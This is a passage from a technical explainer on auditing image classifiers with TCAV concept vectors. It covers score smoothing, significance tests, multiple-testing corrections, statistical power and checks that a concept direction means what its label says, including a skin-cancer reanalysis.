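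- With k = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same mean as a multi-run score from s batches, but the auditor doesn't have to fit the batches. For five batches, k = 0.5.

A picture with a gradient of zero counts as 0.5, which corrects the ordinary score's habit of counting it as negative.

For a difference of means, τ is easy to compute, even in a layer where the matrix C would have billions of entries. The auditor takes the dot product of the picture's gradient with the activation of every concept example and every reference. Then

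τ² = (variance of the products over the concept set)/M + (variance of the products over the reference set)/N

In the case with three zebras, picture B has the gradient (5, −6). Its products with the three striped pictures are 1, −16 and 12, which have a variance of 199. Its products with the three references are −1, −12 and 5, which have a variance of 74.3. So τ² = 199/3 + 74.3/3 = 91.1, and τ = 9.5. The sensitivity S is the difference between the two average products, −1 − (−2.67) = 1.67, so t = 0.17. The table uses the unscaled difference of means for all three pictures. Scaling it to length 1 would change S and τ by the same factor and leave t unchanged.

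| Zebra picture | S | τ | t | Ordinary count | Calibrated (k = 1) | Matched to five batches (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.67 | 3.02 | 3.20 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| B | 1.67 | 9.55 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| C | −5.00 | 11.64 | −0.43 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Class score | | | | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The three class scores are close, but only picture A has a clear sign. Three examples per set are far too few for a reliable τ, so the table only illustrates the arithmetic.

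### One input scored in four ways

To compare the scores, Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of a single input as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N is the total number of examples in both sets. The standard deviation, σ/√N, is the τ used above. Suppose the multi-run score uses five batches and √N·μ/σ = 0.4, so the true sensitivity is positive but small compared with the noise.

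A single ordinary score is 1 with probability Φ(0.4) = 0.66 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.23. Each of the five batches has a fifth of the examples, so the ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.4/√5 = 0.18 and the mean falls to Φ(0.18) = 0.57. Averaging five such scores gives a variance of 0.57 × 0.43/5 = 0.049. The matched smooth score has the same mean of 0.57 and a variance of about 0.03. The calibrated score has a mean of Φ(0.4/√2) = 0.61.

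The true sensitivity is positive, so the ideal score is 1. The last two columns of the table give the score's mean squared distance from 1, first for this input and then for an input with a ratio of 2.

| Score | Mean | Variance | Squared error, ratio 0.4 | Squared error, ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV, one CAV | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Multi-run TCAV, five batches | 0.57 | 0.049 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
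| α-TCAV, matched | 0.57 | 0.031 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| α-TCAV, calibrated | 0.61 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

Low variance alone is a poor reason to choose a score. The multi-run score varies less than the ordinary score partly because it stays closer to 0.5. A score that was always 0.5 would have no variance and a squared error of 0.25, and at a ratio of 0.4 none of the four scores has a much lower error. The examples at that ratio contain little information about the sign, and changing the score can't add any. At a ratio of 2, a single CAV gets the sign right 98% of the time, and splitting the examples into five batches reduces that accuracy.

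### Why the two papers disagree

Schnoor and colleagues prove that the matched score for a whole class equals the average multi-run score, given the CAV from all the examples. It therefore has the same mean as the multi-run score and never a larger variance or squared error. The proof accounts for all the pictures sharing one CAV.

But the result assumes a difference of means, normally distributed activations and a known covariance matrix C. With a difference of means and batches of equal size, the CAV from all the examples is the average of the batch CAVs, so it makes sense that one smooth score can replace the batches. An SVM fitted to all the examples is not the average of SVMs fitted to the batches, so the proof doesn't cover the SVM, for which Wenkmann and Garreau's curves most strongly support splitting.

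Schnoor and colleagues split both the concept pictures and the references across batches, so an auditor with 20 concept pictures and five batches would fit each CAV to four concept pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau split only the references and use every concept picture in every run.

In the earlier case with 20 concept pictures and 200 references, for an input with a ratio of 0.4, five runs with 40 references each and all 20 concept pictures would have a mean of 0.63. This is much closer to the ordinary score's 0.66 than to 0.57, so splitting only the references causes little of the shift towards 0.5 that Schnoor and colleagues criticise. But across repeated draws of both sets, the variance would be about 0.13 rather than 0.049, because all five runs share the error from the concept pictures.

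An auditor can also average many runs without splitting the data. When she bootstraps both sets to measure the stability of her CAV, she can compute a TCAV score for each of the 500 bootstrap CAVs and average the scores. The bootstrap CAVs scatter around the original one roughly as redrawn CAVs scatter around their average. For any picture, the share of bootstrap CAVs that give a positive sensitivity is therefore close to Φ(S/τ), and the average of the 500 scores is close to the calibrated α-TCAV score. This also works for logistic regression, which has no simple formula for τ, but the bootstrap is less reliable for an SVM.

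This is probably the best option with a few dozen concept pictures, because it makes full use of every example and, unlike the usual multi-run score, includes the uncertainty from the concept set.

### The bird experiment

Schnoor and colleagues compared the scores on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs labelled with species and attributes. They took a ResNet-18 trained on general photographs, kept its activations fixed, and trained a new non-linear classifier on them. They used three random seeds and tested ten attributes on ten classes of bird, with total budgets of 40, 160 and 400 examples. For each combination, they drew new examples 250 times and fitted a difference of means. For the multi-run score, they split the examples into five batches, so each batch had eight examples at the smallest budget.

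The true sign of a sensitivity is unknown, so the scores are compared with the signs from a CAV fitted to a separate set of examples. This benchmark CAV has two versions. The pooled version subtracts the average activation of all birds without the attribute from that of all birds with it. Since an attribute is more common in some species than in others, the resulting direction may partly distinguish species. The species-balanced version computes the difference within each species and then averages the differences, giving every species the same weight.

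The ordinary TCAV score varied most between redraws at every budget. The matched score varied least, and its errors for whole classes were close to those of the multi-run score, as the theory predicts. The variance of each class score fell as the budget grew, but generally more slowly than 1/N, even though the CAV variance fell at about that rate.

Smoothing hardly changed which concepts ranked highest. The rankings from the matched score agreed almost perfectly with those from the multi-run score, and so did the rankings from the calibrated and ordinary scores. α-TCAV is therefore of little benefit to an auditor who only wants to know which of ten concepts has the highest score, but it is more useful to one who has to say how certain a score is.

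For some combinations of attribute and class, the pooled and species-balanced benchmarks gave considerably different shares of positive inputs. The calibrated score's probabilities were the most accurate when measured against the pooled benchmark, while the matched score was generally more robust when measured against the species-balanced one. This would make sense if the fitted CAVs partly represented species, because the matched score stays closer to 0.5 and so has a smaller error when the direction is wrong.

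More examples didn't solve this problem. For some of the smooth scores, the error against the species-balanced benchmark even rose slightly as examples were added, because the CAV converged on the pooled direction. In an audit for rulers in skin pictures, diagnoses would take the place of species. If the auditor has pictures with and without rulers for every diagnosis, she can compute the difference of means between the two groups within each diagnosis and average the results.

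The experiment has two limitations. Its comparison of scores for individual inputs leaves out inputs whose benchmark sensitivity is within 2.576 standard errors of zero. This makes the benchmark signs more trustworthy, but it excludes nearly neutral inputs, for which the right score would be 0.5 and the ordinary score does worst. The experiment also used only one estimator, the difference of means, so it doesn't show how smooth scores perform with others.

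### Whether the normal model holds for 20 concept pictures

The calibrated score is a valid probability only if three conditions hold. A fixed input's sensitivity must be normally distributed around its true value across redraws. The auditor must know the standard deviation τ of that distribution. She must also consider every true value, positive or negative, equally likely before seeing the data.

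At M = 20, the normal distribution is a reasonable approximation for a difference of means. The sensitivity is then an average of 20 products minus an average of N products, and averages tend towards a normal distribution even if the products are skewed. If the concept products had a skewness of 2, like an exponential distribution, their average would have a skewness of 0.45. An input with a true sensitivity of zero would then get one of the two signs about 53% of the time, instead of 50%. Schnoor and colleagues also cite Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem in support of normality, but it helps little here because it holds the concept set fixed.

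Twenty pictures also give a usable estimate of τ. If the products are roughly normal, the typical error is about 16%. For a picture with t = 1, an error of that size could shift the calibrated score from 0.84 to as low as 0.81 or as high as 0.88.

A more serious problem is that the formula for τ treats the pictures as independent. In the earlier case with two hospitals, the true variance from both sets was 19, but an auditor who calculated it from the spread of her 20 concept pictures and her references would get about 4.8. If the same holds along a picture's gradient, her τ is half as large as it should be. For a picture with t = 2, she would report a probability of 0.98 instead of the correct 0.84. Resampling whole hospitals would avoid this only if she had more than two hospitals.

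The assumption that all sizes of sensitivity are equally likely also makes the probabilities too extreme if most concepts hardly matter to most classes. Suppose true sensitivities are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation ω. The probability of a positive sign is then

Φ(t · ω / √(ω² + τ²))

If ω equals τ, a picture with t = 1 has a probability of 0.76 rather than 0.84. If ω² = τ²/3, the formula gives exactly the matched score for five batches. An auditor who screens many concepts and expects most to have little effect therefore has good reason to prefer the matched score, even if she does not want to imitate a multi-run analysis.

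The smooth scores still don't measure the size of an effect. A tiny sensitivity gets a score close to 1 if the auditor has enough examples to be sure of its sign. All four scores also depend on the number of examples, so scores from audits of different sizes are hard to compare. The input with a ratio of 0.4 has an average calibrated score of 0.61, which would rise to 0.92 for the same model with 25 times as many examples.

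For a class of 200 melanoma pictures, an auditor can report more than a single score by counting the pictures with t above 2, below −2, and in between. Counts of 90, 10 and 100 would show that half of the class is borderline. If 130 of the 200 sensitivities were positive, the TCAV score would be 0.65, but a reader couldn't tell from it how many signs might change in a redraw. The auditor should also give the median sensitivity, along with the median for a concept known to matter to the class, so readers can judge whether the effect is large.

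## Testing whether a score differs from chance

Any 20 pictures produce a CAV and a TCAV score, even if they have nothing in common. Before reporting a score of 0.65, an auditor must check how often sets of unrelated pictures would score at least as far from 0.5. Kim and colleagues proposed a significance test for this, but with few concept examples it can give a significant result when there is no effect.

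### The original t-test

Kim and colleagues apply a two-sided t-test to the TCAV scores from their runs, typically 500, each with new random references. With s runs, the test statistic is

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √s)

The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true average is 0.5. A Bonferroni correction also divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, m. Here m = 2, so a 5% threshold becomes 2.5%.

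Other researchers compare the scores with those of CAVs fitted to random pictures. Nicolson and colleagues fit 30 CAVs to one concept set, each with its own random references, and fit the random CAVs to pairs of random sets. They compare the two groups of scores with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, and accept a concept if p is below 0.01. The random CAVs usually score close to 0.5 on average, so this is nearly the same as testing whether the concept's scores differ from 0.5.

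The first version tests the null hypothesis that the average score for this particular concept set, over all possible reference sets, is 0.5. The second tests the null hypothesis that this average equals the average score of random CAVs. Rejecting either one shows that the score for these particular pictures differs, on average, from the neutral value. It doesn't show that other pictures of the same concept would give the same result, or that the effect is large.

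The test does filter out scores that depend heavily on the references. In Kim and colleagues' zebra experiment, it filtered out "dotted" despite the concept's high score at one layer of GoogLeNet.

### Five hundred runs of the same 20 pictures

Suppose an auditor has 20 concept pictures, and her scores average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 10 runs, t = 0.05/(0.10/√10) = 1.6, which is not significant. With 500 runs on the same pictures, t = 0.05/(0.10/√500) = 11, and the p-value is far below one in a billion. At this mean and standard deviation, 18 runs are enough to cross the 5% threshold, so she can get a significant result by adding runs without any new concept pictures.

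The 500 runs give a precise average for these 20 pictures but little information about other pictures, just as weighing one patient 500 times gives little information about other patients. The t-test accounts only for variation from the references, although Wenkmann and Garreau describe it as a way to make sure that an effect is not due to random variation.

The size of the error is easy to calculate. Let σc be the standard deviation of the average score from one concept set to another, and σr the standard deviation from one reference set to another. The average of s runs then has the variance

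σc² + σr²/s

but the t-test allows only for the second term. Suppose the "concept" pictures are really a random sample and both standard deviations are 0.10. The table shows how often the test would report an effect at the 5% level, if the scores are roughly normal.

| Runs | False positives |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 30 | 72% |
| 500 | 93% |

Assuming equal standard deviations can understate the false positive rate. In the earlier case with 20 concept pictures and 200 references, the concept pictures contributed ten times as much variance as the references, and at that ratio just 10 runs would give 83% false positives.

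The t-test would be valid if every run had its own concept pictures, as in the multi-run score that Schnoor and colleagues describe. But dividing 20 pictures among ten runs leaves only two to train each CAV.

### False positives in a real network

Pfau and colleagues ran the t-test at five layers of GoogLeNet on combinations that should show no effect (colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark"). The effect was significant every time, even after correction for multiple testing.

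They propose a permutation test instead. Like the earlier check of a classifier's accuracy, it shuffles the labels, but it compares the real score's distance from neutral with the distances of scores from 500 shuffled CAVs. They also replace the sensitivity score with a version called RCAV, which takes an actual step along the CAV and records the change in the class probability. The table shows the false positives for the shark class before correction.

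| Test | With RCAV | With TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

After correction, RCAV with the permutation test had no false positives for either class. Pfau and colleagues attribute the difference to the t-test underestimating how much meaningless scores vary, which fits the calculation above.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. They are consistent with only 15 tests (three textures at five layers), in which case 13% would be two tests. Pfau and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows whether the network ignores colour in aprons or texture in sharks, so some of the 60% for TCAV with the permutation test may be real effects.

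### A test that redraws the concept set

An auditor can avoid the error by comparing her concept set with many random sets of the same size.

1. She computes the score of the real concept set, averaged over ten reference sets.
2. She draws M random pictures, treats them as a concept set, and scores them in exactly the same way, with the same estimator, the same number of references and the same class pictures. She repeats this 999 times.
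3. She counts the random sets whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. The p-value is (count + 1)/1,000.

In the case above, the averages of the random sets would have a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.10²/10) = 0.105. A score of 0.55 is about half a standard deviation from 0.5, so p is about 0.6. With 500 runs per set instead of ten, the standard deviation would be 0.100 and p would still be about 0.6.

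The random sets should resemble the concept set in everything except the concept. If the 20 ruler pictures come from four hospitals, five from each, every random set should also have five pictures from each of four hospitals, with the hospitals redrawn for each set. If 35% of the ruler pictures show melanoma, 35% of the pictures in each random set should too. Otherwise a small p-value may only reflect a difference between hospitals or diagnoses.

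A p-value doesn't show how precise the score is, so she also needs an interval. She can extend the bootstrap she used for the direction by also resampling the class pictures, by patient, and computing a score each time. The middle 95% of these scores gives a rough interval. Having few class pictures makes the score imprecise even when the CAV is perfectly stable. With 50 melanoma pictures, for example, a score of 0.55 has a standard error of 0.07.

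Both this test and the t-test fail at a layer followed only by a linear map, because every score there is 0 or 1. In this test, each random set's score is exactly as far from 0.5 as the real set's, so p is always 1. The t-test might get 500 scores of 1, whose standard deviation of zero makes t infinite.

The solution is to test the size of the sensitivity instead of its sign. With ḡ for the average gradient over the class pictures, the average logit shift is

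D = ḡ · (average concept activation − average reference activation)

D estimates how much the class logit would change if a picture's activation moved by the whole difference between the two averages, assuming the slope stays constant. The auditor compares D with the D of random sets, as she does with the scores. She must not scale the difference between the averages to length 1 here, because its length reflects how clearly the two sets differ.

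### Two hundred tests at once

An audit of 10 concepts at 4 layers for 5 classes involves 200 tests. If no concept has any effect and the p-values are valid, the audit will produce about 10 false positives at the 5% level, five at Kim and colleagues' threshold of 2.5%, and two at Nicolson and colleagues' 1%. At the 93% false-positive rate in the table for 500 runs, it would produce 186.

The false positives also tend to come in groups. Each concept set appears in 20 of the 200 tests, so one lopsided set can produce significant results at several layers and for several classes. Ten significant results for "pen mark" may look like independent confirmations even though they all come from the same 20 pictures.

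The simplest protection is to do fewer tests. Before computing any score, the auditor also records on her data sheet the layer, estimator, statistic and threshold for her main question. She can then test that question at the full 5% level and report everything else as exploratory. If she tries four layers and reports only the most striking one, she has still done four tests.

She can also test the four layers together. For each random set, she measures how far the score is from 0.5 at each layer and records the largest distance. She then compares the concept's largest distance with these. Because each random set goes through all four layers, the test accounts for the correlation between the layers' scores.

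An auditor who tests many separate questions needs a correction for multiple tests, and the right one depends on how much harm a false positive would do. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive. With 200 tests, its threshold is 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The smallest p-value possible with 999 random sets is 0.001, so the auditor would need at least 3,999. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 · k/200, and counts all tests up to that rank as significant. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0006, 0.0009 and 0.004, and the rest are above 0.05. One effect is significant under Bonferroni and four are under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg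 is better for choosing concepts to follow up with new pictures, and Bonferroni is better for a finding that could keep a product off the market.

Researchers have applied several such methods to concept explanations. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) runs a randomization test on each candidate concept direction and controls the false discovery rate, as in a search for disease genes. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) controls the same rate with knockoffs, artificial variables that imitate the real ones but carry no extra information about the answer. This method applies to classifiers that first compute concepts and then predict the class from them, so an auditor can't use it directly on an ordinary network.

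*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) arranges the units of a layer in a tree of nested groups, tests the whole layer first, and moves down a branch only if the test above it was significant. The significance threshold for a group of |C| units out of m is 0.05 · |C|/m, which is 0.05 for the whole layer and 0.05/m for a single unit. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, provided that the tree is fixed in advance and each p-value is valid. The paper uses a network that takes zebrafish DNA as input and looks for units that carry information about the outcome. It doesn't test TCAV scores.

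An auditor could still use the tree structure. With ten suspected shortcuts, four of which are objects lying on the skin, she could test all ten together at the 5% level, the four objects together at 2% and each object alone at 0.5%. A suitable statistic for a group would be the largest distance of any of its concepts' scores from 0.5.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

Suppose the test with 20 ruler pictures gives p = 0.3. The ruler may have no effect, or the audit may have been too small to detect one. To show which effects the audit could have detected, the auditor reports the smallest effect that the test would detect 80% of the time. For a single test at the 5% level, this is about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the significance threshold, plus 0.84 to reach it in 80% of audits.

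A TCAV score with a standard error of 0.10 is significant only above 0.70 or below 0.30, and the smallest reliably detectable score is 0.78. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests, the smallest reliably detectable score rises to 0.95. Using more concept pictures makes the real concept's score steadier but hardly lowers the significance threshold, because the score depends on the CAV's direction and not its length, and 200 random pictures give a direction just as arbitrary as 20 do.

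The average logit shift D doesn't have this problem. Its standard error is

√(sc²/M + s₀²/N)

where sc and s₀ are the standard deviations of the products ḡ · activation over the concept and reference pictures. If both are 2 logits, the smallest detectable shifts are as follows. The fourth column translates the shift for one test into odds, assuming that the other logits stay the same.

| M | N | One test | Change in the odds | One of 200 tests |
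|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 1.31 | × 3.7 | 2.11 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1.26 | × 3.5 | 2.02 |
| 80 | 200 | 0.74 | × 2.1 | 1.19 |
| 80 | 2,000 | 0.64 | × 1.9 | 1.03 |

With 20 ruler pictures and 200 references, the audit would have about a two-in-three chance of missing a shift that doubled the odds of melanoma. If the pictures come from only a few hospitals, the auditor should compute the standard error by bootstrapping over hospitals, and the smallest detectable shift will usually be larger.

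The auditor could write, "We found no significant effect of rulers. With 20 ruler pictures, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1.3 logits, and it could easily have missed smaller ones." She should also give the 95% confidence interval. If D is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.47, the interval runs from −0.4 to 1.4 logits, which includes both no effect and a fourfold increase in the odds.

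Claiming that rulers have no relevant effect takes much more data. The auditor and the reader first have to agree on which effects are negligible, say those within 0.2 logits of zero, and the whole interval must then lie inside that range. Even if D were exactly zero, this would take more than 400 ruler pictures and ten times as many references.

When an auditor can choose between several concept sets, Pfau and colleagues recommend the one whose scores vary least when the labels are shuffled, because it is least likely to miss a real effect. This choice doesn't bias the test as long as the auditor makes it before looking at the real scores.

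### An estimator that includes its own uncertainty

*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) builds the uncertainty into the explanation itself. Its method, U-ACE, uses CLIP, a vision-language model, to measure how well each concept's name fits each picture, so it needs no concept pictures. It then explains a class with a linear regression that predicts the class logit from these measurements.

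The method first estimates how far each concept value can be trusted. Let θ be the angle between the picture and the concept's name in CLIP's activation space. Let α be a second angle, which is small if a linear readout of the audited network can reproduce CLIP's values for the concept and large if it can't. The concept value should then lie between cos(θ + α) and cos(θ − α), which is the range

cos θ · cos α ± sin θ · sin α

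The regression starts by assuming that all weights are near zero, and it holds a concept's weight closer to zero when that concept's average error is larger. It gives a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, and the method ranks concepts by the ratio of the two.

Picking out a relevant concept among many irrelevant ones poses a problem similar to multiple testing. In a simplified model, Piratla and colleagues prove that the chance of ordinary regression ranking the one relevant concept first falls exponentially as irrelevant concepts are added. If each irrelevant concept independently had a 5% chance of beating the relevant one, 50 of them would leave it in first place only 8% of the time. In an experiment with cars and planes, their method, U-ACE, still ranked the relevant concepts highly after the researchers added 50 animal names, while two earlier regression methods got steadily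 worse.

They also explained a scene classifier with 730 concepts, using pictures from ADE20k and Pascal. As a benchmark, they fitted a regression to human concept labels. The first three rows of the table give average differences in rank, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two rows show the number of classes, out of 40, in which each method found a known spurious feature, using an ImageNet classifier and 2,020 candidate words. The two middle columns show the earlier regression methods, based on work by Oikarinen and colleagues and by Yuksekgonul and colleagues.

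| Measure | TCAV | Oikarinen | Yuksekgonul | U-ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from benchmark, ADE20k | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Distance from benchmark, Pascal | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Change between the two datasets | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Spurious feature in top 10 | – | 14 | 22 | 25 |
| Spurious feature in top 50 | – | 31 | 29 | 36 |

U-ACE did best on every measure, but the third row is hard to interpret. The benchmark changed by 0.41 between the datasets, partly because their pictures show different things, so a smaller change isn't necessarily more accurate. Piratla and colleagues also note that they measured how many known spurious features the method finds, but have only anecdotal evidence on how many of its other top concepts are wrong.

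The standard deviations are more useful to an auditor than the ranking. In a test with coloured pictures, Piratla and colleagues removed all red pictures from the set used for the explanation, although the network relied on red. Most of the other methods gave red a wrong importance, whereas U-ACE reported a large uncertainty. But in U-ACE's ranking, a concept missing from the pictures ends up near zero, just like one the network ignores, so if an auditor reports only the ranking, readers can't tell the two apart.

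U-ACE also doesn't account for the error that arises when CLIP represents a concept poorly. Piratla and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it matters most in specialised fields such as medicine. If CLIP associates the name of a skin structure with the wrong visual features, the audited network may still reproduce CLIP's values well, and U-ACE would then report a small error for the wrong concept.

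## Checking that the direction means the concept and that the model uses it

A TCAV score can be stable across redraws and clearly different from chance, yet still reflect something other than the concept it is named after. A score for rulers, for example, may reflect the bluish lighting of the clinic that supplied most of the ruler pictures. Before reporting the score, an auditor needs evidence that the CAV represents rulers and that the network's output changes when a ruler appears in a picture.

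In a study that passed peer review in 2025, Nicolson and colleagues examined three ways a CAV can differ from its label. Its meaning can change between layers, include other concepts, or depend on where the concept appears in the picture. To test for these differences on cases with known answers, they generated Elements, a dataset of artificial pictures with four objects each. Every object has a colour, a shape and a texture, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". Their network, with six convolutional layers, reached 99.98% accuracy on new pictures. The network was very unlikely to reach that accuracy without using the right concepts, so the researchers knew roughly which concepts should matter to each class.

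### The same concept at different layers

Suppose a function f turns the activation a at one layer into the activation at a later layer, and an auditor has fitted a CAV at each, v₁ and v₂. Nicolson and colleagues call the two CAVs consistent if, for every input,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

A step along either CAV would then have the same effect on the rest of the network. They prove that this is possible only if f is a linear map plus a function that repeats exactly with every step of v₁, which is unlikely in a trained network. For example, the common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, adding 1 to −0.5 raises it by 0.5, and adding 1 to −3 changes nothing, so no single v₂ can match all three changes.

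This definition is very strict, and two CAVs that fail it can still give similar TCAV scores. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also measured how often the scores disagree. Their layer consistency score for a concept and a class is

|2 × (share of layers with a TCAV score above the neutral value) − 1|

The score is 1 if all the layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, tested with 16 concepts and six classes at eight layers. If the sign at each of eight layers were decided by a coin toss, the average would be 0.27, so the layers mostly agreed. But the score was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the combinations on Elements and 14% on the photographs. With eight layers, a score that low means at least two had the opposite sign from the others.

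Such contradictions occurred even when the classifiers were accurate. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although the classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at both. In the ResNet-50, the classifiers for "striped" were over 96% accurate at every layer tested. Stripes raised the output for tigers and leopards at a late layer, but earlier layers showed no sensitivity. An auditor who had tested only an earlier layer would have reported that stripes don't affect the model's output for tigers.

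Two layers can give different TCAV scores without either being wrong, because each score is based on a somewhat different version of the concept. When the researchers generated pictures to match the "car" CAVs, the earlier layers produced boxy shapes and the later ones produced recognisable parts of cars. The auditor should choose several layers in advance and report all their scores, including any that disagree.

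### Directions that mix concepts

Nicolson and colleagues call one concept's CAV entangled with a second concept if every activation with the second concept has a larger dot product with the CAV than every activation without that concept. Real activations seldom separate this cleanly, so in practice the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the two concepts' CAVs.

Researchers made three versions of the Elements dataset and trained a network on each. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, although triangles could also be blue or green. In the third, all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

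Entanglement also changed the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles scored high at several layers of the first network, but red also scored high in the second. The second network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures containing striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably does not use red and that the score is misleading.

Perfect accuracy doesn't rule out that the network uses red. In the second version every red object is a triangle, so a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle would never be wrong. The red examples also came from the restricted dataset, so they showed only triangles, and the CAV may have picked up "triangle" from them even if the network represents colour and shape separately. A red striped square, which the network never saw in training, would help tell these two explanations apart.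 If recolouring a striped square from blue to red raises the logit for "striped triangles", the network does use red.

The CAVs for concepts that exclude each other had negative similarities. Nicolson and colleagues take this to mean that the CAV for "red" also represents "not blue" and "not green", and attribute it to how the network learns. The choice of references could also produce this pattern. If K colours are equally common and have perpendicular directions of equal length, the difference of means for red is "red" minus the average of all the colours, and its cosine with the difference of means for green is −1/(K − 1). This is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six, which fits the researchers' observation that the negative similarities were weaker with more colours.

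An auditor can compute a table of cosines between the CAVs for all her concepts in seconds. She should first write down which pairs she expects to be similar, because almost any pattern can look reasonable afterwards. In the ResNet-50, for instance, "sidewalk" was close to "hedge", and many of the hedge pictures turned out to show a hedge beside a road or path.

### Where the concept appears in the picture

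At most layers of a convolutional network, the activation has separate values for each position in the image. A CAV fitted to such a layer can therefore represent "a ruler at the bottom" if most of the examples have the ruler there. Nicolson and colleagues define a CAV as dependent on position if its dot product with every activation that has the concept in one place is larger than its dot product with every activation that has the concept in another.

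Arranging a CAV's entries by position and computing the length of the part at each position shows whether the CAV depends on where the concept appears in the picture. This gives a coarse map of the picture, and positions with values near zero contribute almost nothing to the sensitivity score. CAVs fitted to red objects on the left of the picture had values near zero on the right.

They then trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores for this class, while scores for the same concepts on the right often did not differ significantly from neutral. Position-specific CAVs can therefore be useful for questions about location, such as whether a network reacts to text only in the corner of an X-ray. Preliminary tests on a vision transformer also gave different scores for left and right, though the differences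 were much smaller.

An average over many CAVs can hide the problem. When the researchers averaged the maps of 30 "striped" CAVs, each with its own references, the result was even, although each map was uneven in its own way. An auditor who relies on one CAV should therefore look at that CAV's map.

The auditor can also make a CAV independent of position by giving each channel (one of the numbers recorded at every position) the same weight everywhere. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that this raised their classifiers' accuracy from 83% to 85% on ordinary pictures and from 55% to 57% on pictures with replaced backgrounds. The method is a poor choice for a concept such as dark corners, which is partly defined by position.

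### The melanoma reanalysis

Nicolson and colleagues applied all three checks to a medical case. In 2023, Yan and colleagues had used CAVs from a single layer to study a skin-cancer classifier. Their data were not public, so Nicolson and colleagues built a similar case. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on general photographs, on ISIC 2019 to tell melanoma from other lesions. The resulting model ranked a randomly chosen melanoma above a randomly chosen lesion of another type 91% of the time.

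The concept pictures came from derm7pt, a collection in which specialists had labelled twelve clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks. The researchers labelled three possible shortcuts themselves: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. They fitted 30 CAVs per concept, each with 70 concept pictures and a different set of reference pictures.

With random references, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were barely better than guessing, so the researchers switched to references that specialists had labelled as lacking the concept. Accuracy improved but stayed well below the 80–90% that the classifiers for the three shortcuts reached. The TCAV scores hardly changed. With both kinds of references, irregular structures scored high for melanoma, many of the scores agreed across layers, and the pattern matched what a dermatologist would expect, so an auditor could easily have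 reported that the network uses these concepts as a specialist would.

The cosine similarities showed that she would have had little basis for this. Regular and irregular blood vessels are opposites, so their CAVs should be less similar to each other than to most other CAVs. With the new references, the CAV for irregular vessels was the only one with a positive similarity to the CAV for regular vessels, at 0.11. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared references caused this, and conclude that the CAVs don't represent the concepts they are named after. They consider neither set of clinical scores interpretable, since the CAVs with random references were too inaccurate.

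The choice of contrast probably explains part of the similarity. Pictures with irregular vessels differ from pictures without vessels both in showing vessels and in the vessels being irregular. If these two differences are perpendicular and contribute equally to the CAV, the CAVs for regular and irregular vessels have a cosine of zero, since they share the first difference and have opposite versions of the second. With this contrast, a high score for "irregular vessels" could simply mean that the network reacts to visible vessels. Contrasting irregular vessels directly with regular ones would remove the shared part.

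The shortcut CAVs were more trustworthy. At earlier layers, the map for dark corners was strongest in the corners, as it should be. The map for dark borders was strongest only at the top. Adding flipped copies of the pictures made more of the scores significant, but the results were still weak. The network seemed sensitive to dark corners, though the scores varied widely. For rulers, the scores suggested a positive influence on the melanoma output at one layer and a negative influence at a later layer. The two layers' classifiers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to prefer either.

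### Accurate classifiers and a test with dogs

Accuracy cannot establish what a CAV means. In a November 2025 preprint, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed this with classifiers that recognised objects missing from their own concept examples. They also measured where in the picture a classifier's evidence comes from. A linear classifier adds up contributions from every position, so they could compute how much of the positive total came from the object.

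The share was 16% for ordinary classifiers, 14% for the difference of means, and 23% for classifiers fitted with outlines of the objects. These shares are hard to judge without knowing the average size of the objects, but an auditor can make the same map for her own pictures. If most of the evidence for a "ruler" CAV comes from the skin around the ruler, the CAV's label is wrong.

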